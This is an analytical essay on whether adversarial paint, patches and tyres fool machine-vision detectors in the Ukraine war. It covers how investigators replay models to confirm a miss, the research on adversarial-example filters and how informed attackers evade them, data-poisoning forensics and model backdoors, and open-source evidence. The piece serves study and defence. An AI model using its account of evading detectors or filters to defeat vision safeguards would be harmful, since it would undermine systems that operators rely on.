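
A miss is also weaker evidence when the detector often misses plain vehicles. In both examples, a miss quadruples the odds that the vehicle was patterned (0.80 / 0.20 = 4). This multiplier cannot exceed 1 divided by the miss rate for plain vehicles, because a detector can miss at most 100% of patterned ones. If Ukraine's Avengers system misses 30% of plain vehicles, in line with the country's defence ministry figure, the limit is about 3.3. If thick dust makes a detector miss 90% of plain vehicles, the limit is about 1.1, and a miss is almost worthless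 as evidence.

A miss is stronger evidence when the detector is very reliable. If the detector missed only 1% of plain vehicles but 80% of patterned ones, a single miss would raise the probability that the vehicle was patterned from 1% to about 45%. Repeated misses of the same truck would strengthen the case further, but by less than if they were independent, because the same dust or camera angle may explain all of them.

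### How many encounters it would take

Over many encounters, an effective pattern should show up as a higher miss rate for the vehicles that carry it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the detector misses 20% of plain vehicles and 30% of patterned ones. A standard formula gives the number of encounters needed with each kind:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.70) / (0.30 − 0.20)² ≈ 290

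The figure 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance. If the pattern did nothing, an analyst would still have a 5% chance of concluding that it made a difference. The figure 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means the analyst has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

The number of encounters an analyst needs depends heavily on how much the adversarial pattern raises the miss rate. About ten encounters with the pattern and ten without it would be enough to tell a miss rate of 20% from one of 80%, but telling 20% from 25% would take about 1,090 of each. Patterns often lose much of their strength outdoors, so the number needed may be closer to the larger figure.

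If patterned vehicles are rare, the analyst also has to wait for enough of them to appear. If 1% of vehicles were patterned, the analyst would need only about 170 patterned ones, because there would be so many plain ones for comparison. But finding those 170 would take about 17,000 encounters in total, and for each one, someone would have to confirm independently that the vehicle was in view.

The encounters would also have to be separate events, not successive frames of one video. Even ten trucks filmed on one flight share the same camera, height and weather. If ten vehicles were encountered on each flight, all patterned or all plain, and the results within a flight had a correlation of just 0.1, the number of encounters needed with each kind would rise from 290 to about 550.

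Combat can produce thousands of encounters, but rarely under comparable conditions. Suppose a detector misses 10% of vehicles in clear air and 50% in dust, and a pattern painted on some vehicles has no effect on it. If plain vehicles spend a quarter of their time in dust, the detector misses 20% of them. If patterned vehicles spend half their time in dust, perhaps because their crews work closest to the front, it misses 30%. An analyst who collected 290 encounters with each kind of vehicle would probably find a statistically significant difference and might attribute it to the pattern, when the cause was the difference in exposure to dust.

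The analyst could just as easily miss a real effect if crews painted only the trucks that had to drive in daylight on open roads, because those trucks would be easier to see. The analyst would need to compare patterned and plain vehicles in the same dust, at the same distance and from the same angle, which divides the data into smaller groups. Alblas and colleagues found a difference of 43 percentage points between the best and worst of the Ukrainian videos they tested, more than four times the difference in this example.

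The comparison also gets harder over time because armies retrain their detectors, and crews repaint their vehicles or copy whatever seems to work. An analyst who combines encounters from March and September may be combining results from two models and two paint patterns.

### The missing denominator

A miss rate is the number of targets a detector missed divided by the number that were in view. The side that owns the detector can count the targets it found. It does not automatically know how many others there were, because a drone that passes a truck without detecting it records no event to count. Vinaykumar and Kamasani call this failure silent. The operator gets the same empty frame whether nobody is below or the detector cannot detect the people who are.

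A human operator watching the same video may see some targets that the AI misses, but not at every distance. In *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, a Ukrainian-language report for Radio Svoboda, Vasyl Martyshchenko quotes someone who praises AI for spotting a target a kilometre away that the operator might not see. If the AI misses a target at that distance, the operator may have no way of noticing.

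Public strike totals also leave out the targets that drones overlooked. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) says that Ukrainian drones hit more than 200,000 Russian targets in June 2026. That figure is not carefully documented, but readers could not tell from even an exact count of hits how many other targets the drones had overlooked.

Published strike footage is even more selective. A clip usually exists because a drone found something, and someone posted it because the drone hit its target or the explosion was impressive. Few people would post ten minutes of an empty-looking road, even if a well-disguised truck were parked beside it. The footage therefore shows vehicles such as Russia's striped trucks mainly when the disguise failed or the operator was not relying on a model.

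Suppose 100 patterned and 100 plain vehicles use a road, and the detector misses 80 of the patterned ones and 20 of the plain ones. If every vehicle it finds is destroyed in a published clip, viewers see 20 patterned and 80 plain vehicles explode. They could reasonably conclude that few vehicles are patterned and that the pattern doesn't save them, even though half the vehicles are patterned and the pattern saves most of those.

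Research that relies on public footage has this bias too. The vehicle-tracking test set in *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025) comes from Telegram, X and YouTube, and its creators looked for clips with at least two vehicles. Such clips are useful for testing a tracker, but they cannot show how often drones flew over vehicles without detecting them.

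### What a later review would require

An army that keeps all its video, including the uneventful parts, doesn't have to rely on published clips. Reviewers can later search the footage for vehicles the detector failed to report and check whether patterned ones are over-represented. Very large collections of footage already exist. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that the company Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone AI on 500,000 hours of video from the war.

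The footage would run continuously for 57 years. Reviewers who each watched 2,000 hours a year would need a combined 250 working years to watch it all at normal speed. They could review a random sample instead, as long as it included stretches in which the detector had reported nothing. Choosing clips because they showed explosions would bring back the bias the reviewers were trying to avoid.

A second detector could find some of the targets the first one missed, since different models sometimes miss different things. In the mildest low-light test on high-altitude images, one of Vinaykumar and Kamasani's detectors found 45% of the people while another found none. In the darkest test, however, all three detectors found nobody. A road may therefore not be empty even when every model reports that it is, and human reviewers may see no more than the models if the camera recorded too little light.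 Some misses would be discovered only through another source, such as a thermal camera, a captured document or a patrol that found the truck.

The reviewers would also need to know the model's version, threshold and scores, as well as the height, distance, angle and weather. Without these details, they could count misses but could not compare those that happened under similar conditions. They would need to keep the images in the form the model received, because compressing them for storage can change the scores if the images are later replayed through the model.

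Software can help sort the failures, but it may sort them by the wrong feature. Alblas and colleagues built a system that groups similar images and describes what each group has in common. They first tried it on photographs of dogs to which they had added artificial rain, snow, blur or blocked-out areas. This damage had reduced a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 38%. The system formed three groups that largely matched the types of damage.

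The groups of Ukrainian vehicle pictures mostly matched the three source videos. In one group, nearly all from the low-quality video, the classifier was right about only 44% of the pictures. The automatic description of that group included silhouette, colour, angle, background and lighting, but not the poor video quality. If every patterned truck had appeared in that video, the system could not have separated the pattern's effect from the footage's. Reviewers would have a better chance of separating them with video that shows patterned and plain trucks side by side, in the same light and through the same camera.

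## What an investigation of the model and its logs could establish

The army that owns a detector can study a single miss by running the same images through the same model again, without waiting for hundreds of encounters. In about the best case for an investigator, a patrol finds a truck with a garish printed sheet across its roof, in a field that a drone filmed the day before. The drone's detector reported nothing, and the drone returned with its recordings intact.

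### Running the flight again

The investigators first collect the raw images from the drone's camera, the exact version of the model, its threshold, and the software that resized each image before the model received it. They also need the flight log, which shows whether the crew had switched the detector on. If it was on, they have established the first of the five facts, that a model was in use.

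Next they try to reproduce the error. If the truck again scores 0.31 against a threshold of 0.5, and the patrol's report confirms that the truck was there, they have the third fact, that the model erred. If the truck scores 0.62, something in the laboratory differs from the flight, perhaps a compressed copy of the video or a later version of the model. They have to find the difference before they can conclude anything about the sheet.

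Then they remove the sheet from the images digitally and run the model a third time. If the truck's score rises from 0.31 to 0.80, the sheet probably caused the miss, which is the fourth fact. Some defences against adversarial patches automate this step by finding a suspicious area and erasing it. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested such defences on images of people with patches. Across eleven object detectors, average precision was 31% with the patches in place and 77% after the best defence was applied. Filling the patch with black was usually enough.

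An edited image is still a guess about what the camera would have recorded without the sheet. Investigators can check the guess by filling the sheet's area in several ways, such as with black, plain paint or the roof of a similar truck. Because they have the truck, they can also remove the sheet and fly the same drone over it at the same height. They still need the original frames, and a sharp photograph taken from beside the truck would not replace them, because a patch that works from one position may fail from another. *AdvScene* (2026) is mainly about how well a fixed patch keeps working as viewpoint, distance, camera pose and scene change.

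Removing the sheet shows that the covering mattered, but any covering might have done the same. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, a random patch on a car's roof had much of the effect of an optimised one. Investigators can therefore paste other patterns of the same size onto the truck. If they try 999 and the real sheet produces a lower score than all of them, a sheet drawn at random from the same collection would do that only about once in 1,000 times. This is stronger evidence if the collection consists of tarpaulins and camouflage nets, which an ordinary crew would have used, than if it consists of squares of coloured noise.

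Finally, the investigators can test whether somebody computed the pattern against this model or one like it. An optimising algorithm keeps adjusting a pattern until small changes stop lowering the detection score. If small changes to the sheet nearly always raise the truck's score, that suggests optimisation, since an ordinary tarpaulin would be at such a low point only by chance. The investigators can also test the sheet on other models. If it defeats only the version the army was flying that month, the enemy may have had a copy. If it defeats many detectors, its designer may have used a substitute model, or the sheet may confuse detectors without having been optimised. Printing, fading and distance weaken both kinds of evidence.

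### Why intent stays open

The second fact, that the enemy altered the model's input in order to fool it, concerns intent. A pattern closely tuned to the army's own model would be strong circumstantial evidence of intent, because such a pattern is very unlikely to arise by chance. If the pattern shows no sign of tuning, intent remains uncertain, because the crew may have guessed at what would confuse a detector, or they may have wanted to hide from pilots or keep the rain off.

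Even a dramatic effect can arise by accident. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme run by IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research body, to find hidden backdoors in models. A backdoor makes a model fail whenever a chosen signal, the trigger, appears. The programme found that models often develop similar weaknesses on their own by learning false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural Trojans" and write that they make it harder to distinguish a flawed model from an attacked one. A detector trained mostly on trucks with dark roofs might miss any truck under a bright sheet, even if nobody had planted a backdoor, and the replay test would correctly find that the sheet caused the miss.

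Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as a captured order, a prisoner, or a file on the designer's computer. The replay test doesn't settle the fifth fact either, because it shows what the model would have reported, not what people would have done in response. Mission records help with this, because if the crew attacked every other truck the detector reported that afternoon, they would probably have attacked this one too.

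### Why the evidence is rarely available

The drone in the example returned, but an attack drone that hits something destroys its own computer and any images and scores stored on it. The pilot's station may have recorded the video as it arrived by radio, with any noise and gaps the link added. If the model ran on the drone, it worked from a cleaner picture, so replaying the ground recording may give different scores.

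A drone that returns may have stored little data. Uncompressed high-definition colour video at 30 frames a second takes up about 670 gigabytes an hour, so a cheap drone will compress it, keep short clips or store nothing. A list of possible detections that scored below the model's threshold would take up almost no space. It would at least show that the model had given something in the scene a low score, such as 0.31, but someone would have had to set the drone to save the list beforehand.

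The army may also no longer have the model it used. Suppose developers install a new version every two weeks, and four months after a flight the army learns from a captured document that some of the trucks below carried adversarial patterns. By then, developers have replaced the model about eight times. If the army kept only the newest version, investigators can test whether the patterns fool that version, but not whether they fooled the one used on the flight.

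Different parties hold the remaining evidence. The drone unit has the video, a company has the model and its training data, and the enemy has the truck. Reese and colleagues note that organisations often get models from outside suppliers and can see little or none of the data behind them. A company may be reluctant to hand over a model it sells, or to help show that the model failed. Journalists usually have only a photograph of the truck. They can run the photograph through a public detector, but the result applies only to that detector.

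### Software that looks for adversarial inputs

An investigation starts only when someone has a reason to suspect something. An army could try to automate this step with a filter that checks every image and flags signs of an attack. Researchers have been building such filters for about a decade, and other researchers have been defeating them.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten filters from seven papers against three kinds of attacker. One did not know that a filter existed, one knew how it worked but not its parameters, and one knew everything about it. Six filters did much worse than their designers believed, even against the attacker who did not know about them. Against the fully informed attacker, five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

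One filter, for example, relied on training a classifier of handwritten digits to put adversarial images in a separate class. It caught 98.5% of attacks by someone unaware of it. When Carlini and Wagner designed attacks to fool both the filter and the classifier, they succeeded every time, and the average change to the image grew by only about 10%. Even against an unaware attacker, the filter did badly on small colour photographs, where it had to raise false alarms on 40% of ordinary images to catch 70% of attacks.

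Carlini and Wagner concluded that the traits people had used to identify adversarial images were produced by particular attack methods. An investigator therefore has no trait to look for that all adversarial images share, and an image that passes a filter may still be adversarial. An army that keeps its filter secret might still detect some attacks, since several filters did far better against attackers who had not planned for them.

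*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a mathematical reason to distrust filters with impressive results. Suppose a classifier with a filter labels an image correctly, and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within a distance ε of it. The theorem states that one can then build a classifier that never rejects anything and correctly labels every altered version within ε/2.

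The construction is short. Given an altered image x̂, run the original system. If the system accepts x̂, use its label. If it rejects x̂, search for any image x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that it accepts, and use the label it gives to x′. The search always succeeds, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts x. The label is also correct, because x′ cannot be far from x:

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

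The original system handles every input within ε of x correctly, so if it accepts x′, its label for x′ must be correct. If the original system fails on 10% of images at distance ε, for example, the new one fails on at most 10% at ε/2. Tramèr proved a similar result in the other direction.

Researchers already know roughly how hard it is to build classifiers that resist attack, so they can use the theorem to check claims about filters. Tramèr examined 14 published filters, and the claims for 12 of them implied that classifiers far better than any in existence were possible. One filter's results implied a classifier with 75% accuracy under attack, while the best known classifier managed 30% against attacks of the same size. Most of the designers had tested their filters only against fixed attacks that were not adapted to the filter.

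The theorem does not rule out a good filter, because the search for x′ may take an impractical amount of computing. A good filter would still be surprising, assuming that extra computing alone would not produce a much more robust classifier. The theorem also requires a distance measure under which going from x to x′ by way of x̂ is never shorter than going directly. The usual measure of a patch, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, does not meet this requirement. Tramèr left patches as an open question, and they are the kind of attack an army could most easily put on a truck.

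Recent tests of defences against patches gave mixed results. Zheng and colleagues used 94 kinds of patch and found that many defences worked well against the usual garish patches but poorly against natural-looking ones. For one defence, the overlap between the area it flagged and the actual patch was 77% for a garish type and 11% for a natural-looking type. The natural-looking patches also did less harm, leaving average precision at about 73%, against 37% for the garish type. Attackers who knew the defence could often get past it. In physical tests, one of the defences that had done best on digital images tended to mistake people for patches. These tests used a phone camera at distances of up to nine metres, so they provide little evidence about how the defences would perform on a drone at 120 metres.

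Filters have improved against small changes spread over the whole image. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a second network to check the first one's answers, using attacks aimed at both. When the attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 255, informed attacks got past the new filter 51% to 57% of the time, depending on the set of images, and past four older types of filter at least 97% of the time. When the limit applied to the total change instead, a different attack got past the new filter 38% of the time on one set of images and about 95% on the other two. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes from the longer record that no defence yet combines practical strength, mathematical guarantees and the ability to work on large models.

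The new filter also rejected about 5% of ordinary images. On a drone that checked one image a second, it would raise about 180 false alarms an hour, and where attacks are rare, almost every alarm would be false. An alarm could help an army decide which footage to replay, but it could not confirm an attack.

### Tracing an error back to the training data

Data poisoning requires a different investigation, because the image in front of the camera may be ordinary. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method for tracing one misclassified input back to the training examples responsible. A single corrupted picture usually has little effect, so the method looks for sets of pictures that together caused the error.

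It first sorts the training examples into two clusters according to how each one pushes the model's parameters. It then makes the model forget one cluster, by training it further until it has no opinion about those examples while keeping what it learned from the rest. If the model is still at least as confident in its wrong answer, the cluster was innocent and the method discards it. In symbols, a cluster is innocent if

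ℓ(F(xₐ), yₐ) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(xₐ), yₐ)

Here xₐ is the misclassified input, yₐ the wrong label, F the original model, F⁻ the model after forgetting, and ℓ a measure of error that falls as the model's confidence in yₐ rises. The method then splits the remaining examples and repeats the process until it can discard no more.

In one experiment, the original model had about 91% confidence in the wrong label (ℓ = 0.09). Making it unlearn an innocent cluster of training examples raised that confidence to about 98% (ℓ = 0.02), while making it unlearn the poisoned cluster lowered it to about 0.1% (ℓ = 6.91). Removing innocent examples strengthened the error because they had been counteracting the poison.

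Shan and colleagues tried the method on nine combinations of attack and data set, with 1,000 errors for each. At least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned ones. One attack caused a face-recognition model to misidentify anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses. Tracing took between 2 minutes and about three and a half hours on a single machine. When attackers tried to disguise their poison as harmless data, the method lost less than four percentage points of accuracy, and the attacks became much weaker.

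The method can also show that poisoning was not the cause. An ordinary error depends on the model as a whole, so making the model forget either cluster should affect the error, and the method then discards neither. Shan and colleagues tested the method on evasion attacks and ordinary errors, and it never wrongly identified poisoning as the cause. But it produces the same result for both, so it cannot distinguish an error caused by an adversarial pattern on a truck from one caused by dust on the lens.

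To use the method of Shan and colleagues, an investigator needs the model, the whole training procedure, every training example, and the exact input that went wrong. They tested it on classifiers, which always give some label. An object detector that misses a truck gives none, so somebody would have to adapt the method. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, built a tracing method for models that many parties train together without pooling their data. In the 2024 version of their paper, they report that the method of Shan and colleagues does less well when the training data is unbalanced. Battlefield collections are probably unbalanced, with many pictures of common trucks and few of rare launchers.

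Finding the training examples that caused an error does not show who supplied them. Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker might design an error so that the method blames an innocent supplier, and they want a person to confirm any accusation. They also point out that assigning blame requires reliable records of where each example came from. If developers took footage from social media, those records may lead only to an anonymous account. Frames that a tired annotator mislabelled might also look much like sabotage.

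Investigators who have the model but not its training data can still look for a backdoor. Teams in the IARPA programme either searched the parameters for statistical oddities or worked backwards to find an input that triggered the failure. The first method is fast, but it works best on small models and requires comparable models to check against. The second was arguably more successful but needed much more computing. Both methods can also find weaknesses that nobody planted.

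### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

Military investigators have explained a fatal machine misclassification that involved no enemy deception. On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry.

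The Patriot recognised missiles using criteria that engineers had written, not a model that had learned from examples. The criteria covered flight path and other traits, including the lack of a reply to an electronic identification request. They were very broad because the engineers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The board thought that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles that Iraq was known to have.

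The board found eight contributory factors. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault its crew did not know about. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification signal. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. They had about one minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

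The investigators had the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses, and they exchanged information openly with a parallel US Army investigation. The board wrote that it could not have built such an accurate picture without the US Army's help. The defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) announced the findings to Parliament on 14 May 2004, nearly 14 months after the shooting, though the board may have finished earlier.

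Even then, the board was sure that the identification equipment had failed but not sure why. It ruled out external damage, judged a loss of power the most likely cause, and recommended further research. If an enemy had disabled the equipment, the battery's screen would have looked the same, and the investigators would have had to find the interference among seven other things that had gone wrong.

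In most respects the inquiry was easier than one into an adversarial attack would be. Everyone knew at once that something had gone wrong, whereas a truck that a model misses may drive on unnoticed. The investigators could read the Patriot's criteria and see why the Tornado met them, but a neural network's parameters contain no readable list of criteria. The two militaries were also allies, and both wanted to find the cause, whereas after an adversarial attack the enemy would be best able to explain the pattern on the truck.

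## Tyres on bombers and striped trucks in the war in Ukraine

Journalists have to rely on open-source reporting to judge whether an adversarial attack has worked in Ukraine, because they cannot rerun a model or read a flight log. Their sources are satellite images, photographs on Telegram, and statements by officers, officials and academics. These sources provide the most evidence about two Russian measures, the tyres that appeared on bombers in 2023 and the stripes that appeared on army trucks in 2026.

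### Tyres at Engels

Bombers from Engels-2, a Russian air base about 300 miles (480 kilometres) from the Ukrainian border, launch cruise missiles at Ukraine. In late August 2023, satellite images showed odd coverings on a couple of them, and sharper images soon showed that these were tyres. *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack*, published by the American military news site The War Zone, counted at least five Tu-95MS and three Tu-160 bombers with tyres on top. In September, Fighterbomber, a Telegram channel with ties to the Russian air force, posted a photograph of a tyre-covered Su-34, a smaller strike aircraft. For *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires*, The War Zone obtained a satellite image of an Su-34 on the same parking spot, apparently under the same covering. These images leave no serious doubt that Russia changed how its aircraft look from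 above.

The reason for the tyres is less certain, but The War Zone's preferred explanation is that they were meant to confuse missiles that identify targets from images. Ukraine had just adapted its Neptune anti-ship missile to hit targets on land, and first used it that way on 23 August. A Ukrainian official told the site that satellite navigation takes the missile to a chosen location, where an infrared camera looks for a match to a stored image. Missiles of this type generally abort the attack if they find no match. Tyres warm and cool differently from metal, so a layer of them could break up the aircraft's outline in infrared.

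The timing supports this explanation, because Ukrainian drones had attacked Engels repeatedly without any tyres appearing. But the land-attack Neptune had a reported range of about 400 kilometres, too short to reach Engels without modifications, and Ukraine's allies did not let it fire their similar missiles into Russia. If the tyres were a response to the Neptune, Russia was preparing for a missile that could not yet reach the base, which is possible because the same official spoke of plans to strike Moscow.

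The tyres might also have been meant as armour. The War Zone considers this highly unlikely because the covering is full of gaps, would probably not stop an attack, and could feed a fire started by a small drone. These are good reasons to think that tyres make bad armour, but weaker evidence that Russian ground crews had some other purpose, since Russian troops had earlier tied logs to their trucks as protection.

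Fighterbomber did not explain the tyres' purpose. It said they were apparently the only thing the air force could do quickly, and called for light shelters at airfields near Ukraine. The War Zone took the request for light rather than hardened shelters as a sign that the tyres were meant to confuse sensors. But a light roof can also set off a small drone before it reaches the aircraft, so the request fits either explanation. Alternatively, the tyres may have been meant to interfere with satellite radar, since tyres are known to degrade its images.

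The best evidence of deception at Engels is the bomber silhouettes painted on the tarmac. Flat paint cannot protect anything, so they must have been meant to mislead. They could have been intended for a missile's seeker or for a person studying satellite photographs. The tyres beside the silhouettes may have had a different purpose.

### Image matching without machine learning

Even if the tyres were meant for the Neptune's seeker, they may not count as an adversarial attack, because a missile can match images without having learned anything. Engineers have long done this with fixed formulas. A standard one, normalised correlation, compares the brightness of each pixel in the camera's picture, I, with the same pixel in the stored picture, T:

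r = Σ(Iᵢ − Ī)(Tᵢ − T̄) / √[Σ(Iᵢ − Ī)² · Σ(Tᵢ − T̄)²]

Ī and T̄ are the average brightnesses of the two pictures. The result, r, is 1 if the pictures have the same pattern and around 0 if they are unrelated. The missile accepts a match when r exceeds a limit its engineers chose.

Tyres would lower r by adding a pattern that the stored picture lacks. If this pattern is uncorrelated with the aircraft's own and has k times its variance, r falls from 1 to 1/√(1 + k). Tyres whose brightness varied as much as the bomber's (k = 1) would cut r to 0.71. A seeker that requires an r of at least 0.8 would then reject the bomber, but one that requires only 0.6 would still accept it.

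Nobody has published how the Neptune compares its images. If it uses a fixed formula like this one, the tyres are a countermeasure against sensors, like smoke and netting, however well they work. If it uses a trained neural network, they could be an adversarial attack. The doubt about the first of the five facts, that a model was in use, is therefore more basic than usual, because the weapon may not contain a machine-learning model at all.

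### "Classic unclassified example"

At a CSIS discussion in September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that when a plane seen from above has tyres on its wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". She called this a "sort of classic unclassified example". The War Zone ran the headline "Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers U ...".

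Moore's published remarks don't go that far. She made a claim about how computer vision models respond to tyres, but did not say what Russian commanders intended or whether any Ukrainian weapon had failed. She did speak of an "adversary" who changes what it does visually and, once the other side has adapted, puts something else on top, which suggests that she regarded the tyres as a deliberate trick against machine vision. But she was using them to argue that soldiers should be able to label new images and have a model retrained without waiting six months. A cheap object that makes an expensive model fail supports that argument well, whatever the Russians intended.

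Moore's position probably gave her access to secret intelligence, and her use of the word "unclassified" suggests that she knew of other examples. But she did not attribute her statement about tyres to intelligence, and Central Command is responsible for the Middle East, not for Russia or Ukraine. She gave no test results, so "a lot of models" could mean that American engineers had tried tyres on a dozen detectors, or that she had heard about the problem from colleagues.

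The War Zone had an interest in the stronger reading because it had proposed the seeker explanation a year earlier, and it pointed this out in its report. When striped trucks appeared in 2026, the site cited the tyres as a precedent and said that a senior American technologist had confirmed their purpose. RFE/RL described the same remarks more cautiously, as an example Moore raised during a discussion of AI targeting.

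Moore's statement makes it more likely that tyres can cause some vision models to make mistakes, but it does not show that Ukraine used such a model against Engels or that one failed there.

### What raids on the bombers can show

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked several Russian bomber bases with small drones it had smuggled nearby in trucks. Its published video shows drones reaching Tu-95s with tyres on their wings, but this doesn't prove that the tyres had failed.

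Whether the tyres failed depends on what they were for. Pilots steered the drones remotely through Russian mobile phone networks while watching live video, and a person can easily recognise a bomber covered in tyres. The clips suggest that the tyres failed as armour, at least on the aircraft shown. They provide almost no evidence about whether tyres would fool an image-matching missile, because no such missile was involved.

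According to the SBU, some drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route, and their warheads detonated automatically at the chosen target. If that software had to recognise a bomber, the raid may have included a real test of the tyres against machine vision. To learn the result, an outsider would need to know which drones had switched to AI, whether their targets carried tyres, and what the software detected as each drone approached. The SBU has not published these details. If a drone came down beside a tyre-covered bomber, its software might have misidentified the aircraft, but the drone might also have run out of battery or hit an obstacle.

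Ukraine has since struck Engels too. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 28, 2026* (2026), President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukrainian forces had hit a Tu-95MS there, and satellite imagery purportedly of the base shows damage to a bomber's right wing. The damage doesn't show what guided the weapon or whether the aircraft had tyres on it when it was hit.

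### Stripes on the supply roads

In spring 2026 Ukraine stepped up its drone attacks on Russian supply trucks as far as 200 kilometres behind the front. Photographs of trucks in bold black-and-white paint began to circulate in late May. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, distinguished two patterns on Ural and KamAZ trucks: fairly straight zebra stripes and swirling shapes like leaves. Both cover nearly the whole vehicle, including the wheels. Commentators compared them to the "dazzle" paint of the First World War, which made it hard for submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed.

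The purpose of the stripes is better documented than that of the tyres, because people on the Russian side have described it. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a repost of a France 24 article, quotes a Russian military blogger who captioned a photograph "An attempt to confuse the guidance systems of enemy drones". Another blogger named the Hornet, an American-made attack drone. *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026), from the Russian outlet www1.ru, also reports that the paint was aimed at the Hornet's optical systems, but attributes this only to "available information". The bloggers may have learned the purpose from the soldiers who painted the trucks, or may have inferred it from the photographs, as other observers did.

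The photographs of striped trucks are fairly strong evidence of an attempt to fool machine vision, because the stripes have no other obvious purpose. They make a truck much more conspicuous to people, so they are useless as ordinary camouflage, and they don't protect against an explosion. But the photographs don't show how many trucks were painted, and a few experimental vehicles could account for all the early images.

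### The Hornet's cameras and its operator

The Hornet's manufacturer, Perennial Autonomy, does not publish its specifications. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026), written for the Ukrainian news site Militarnyi, describes the drone using only media reports and what Russians had found in the wreckage, to avoid giving Russia new information. Much of what the public knows about the drone's sensors therefore comes from the Russian forces it attacks. The date of its first use is also uncertain, since Shumlianskyi wrote that Ukraine had used it since spring 2025, while RFE/RL dated its use to spring 2026.

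According to Shumlianskyi, the Hornet has two daytime cameras, one pointing forward and one down. It usually flies along roads at heights up to 200 metres. Software identifies objects in the video and shows the operator the types of target it finds, and the operator decides which to attack. The drone can then lock on and dive by itself.

The stripes could affect these stages differently. During the search, the software has to recognise a truck among trees, houses and other vehicles. If the paint pushes the score below the threshold, the operator gets no prompt. Once the operator has chosen a truck, the drone only has to keep following it, and may no longer need to recognise it as a truck. Software that tracks a patch of high contrast might follow a striped truck more easily than a green one. Newdick thought the painters were probably trying to avoid detection during the search, but one of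 the Russian bloggers said the Hornet's AI operates in the final phase of the flight instead.

Each kind of failure would leave different evidence. If the software missed a truck during the search, the truck would drive on. If the drone lost its lock, it would hit the ground nearby, and somebody could photograph the wreck. Shumlianskyi's article includes a picture of a Hornet that failed in an attack on a truck. But he also reported that the automatic dive sometimes misses because the system has not accounted for a small obstacle or cannot turn sharply enough. A wrecked Hornet beside a striped truck would therefore have to be investigated like any other miss to establish whether the stripes caused it.

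Reports also differ on how much the operator does. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian government programme for military technology, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strikes. *Ukraine’s “Hornet” Drone Is Now Hunting Russian Trucks on Its Own* (Khomenko) describes footage from April 2026 of a drone with an automated targeting system striking trucks. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who told the publisher Janes that most Hornet strikes used AI guidance and targeting. These accounts are compatible, because a human can authorise every strike even if software finds the truck and steers the drone into it.

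The stripes would matter most if the operator depends on the prompts. RFE/RL noted that the Hornet's design could let one person supervise several drones, and that person couldn't study every stretch of road. An operator watching video from a single drone may see the truck before the software reports it, and the stripes would make it easier to spot. The Kyiv Independent (2026) reported that fighters of Ukraine's Azov corps added a Starlink satellite link to the drone. The link makes live video harder to jam, so a person can more easily keep watching.

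Shumlianskyi said the cameras can acquire a target at 300 to 500 metres. The drone cruises at 100 to 120 kilometres an hour, so it covers that distance in about 9 to 18 seconds. Stripes that delayed a prompt by a few seconds could therefore matter even if the software eventually recognised the truck, although the drone could turn around and make another pass.

### What the paint might do to a detector

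Todd Humphreys, the Texas engineer who called the striped trucks out of distribution, also said that an AI that encounters one "may not realize what it is looking at" (UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine*, 2026). Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy gave RFE/RL a similar explanation. Green paint and the letter Z, a symbol of the Russian invasion, would be obvious cues for a detector to learn, and the stripes cover or compete with them.

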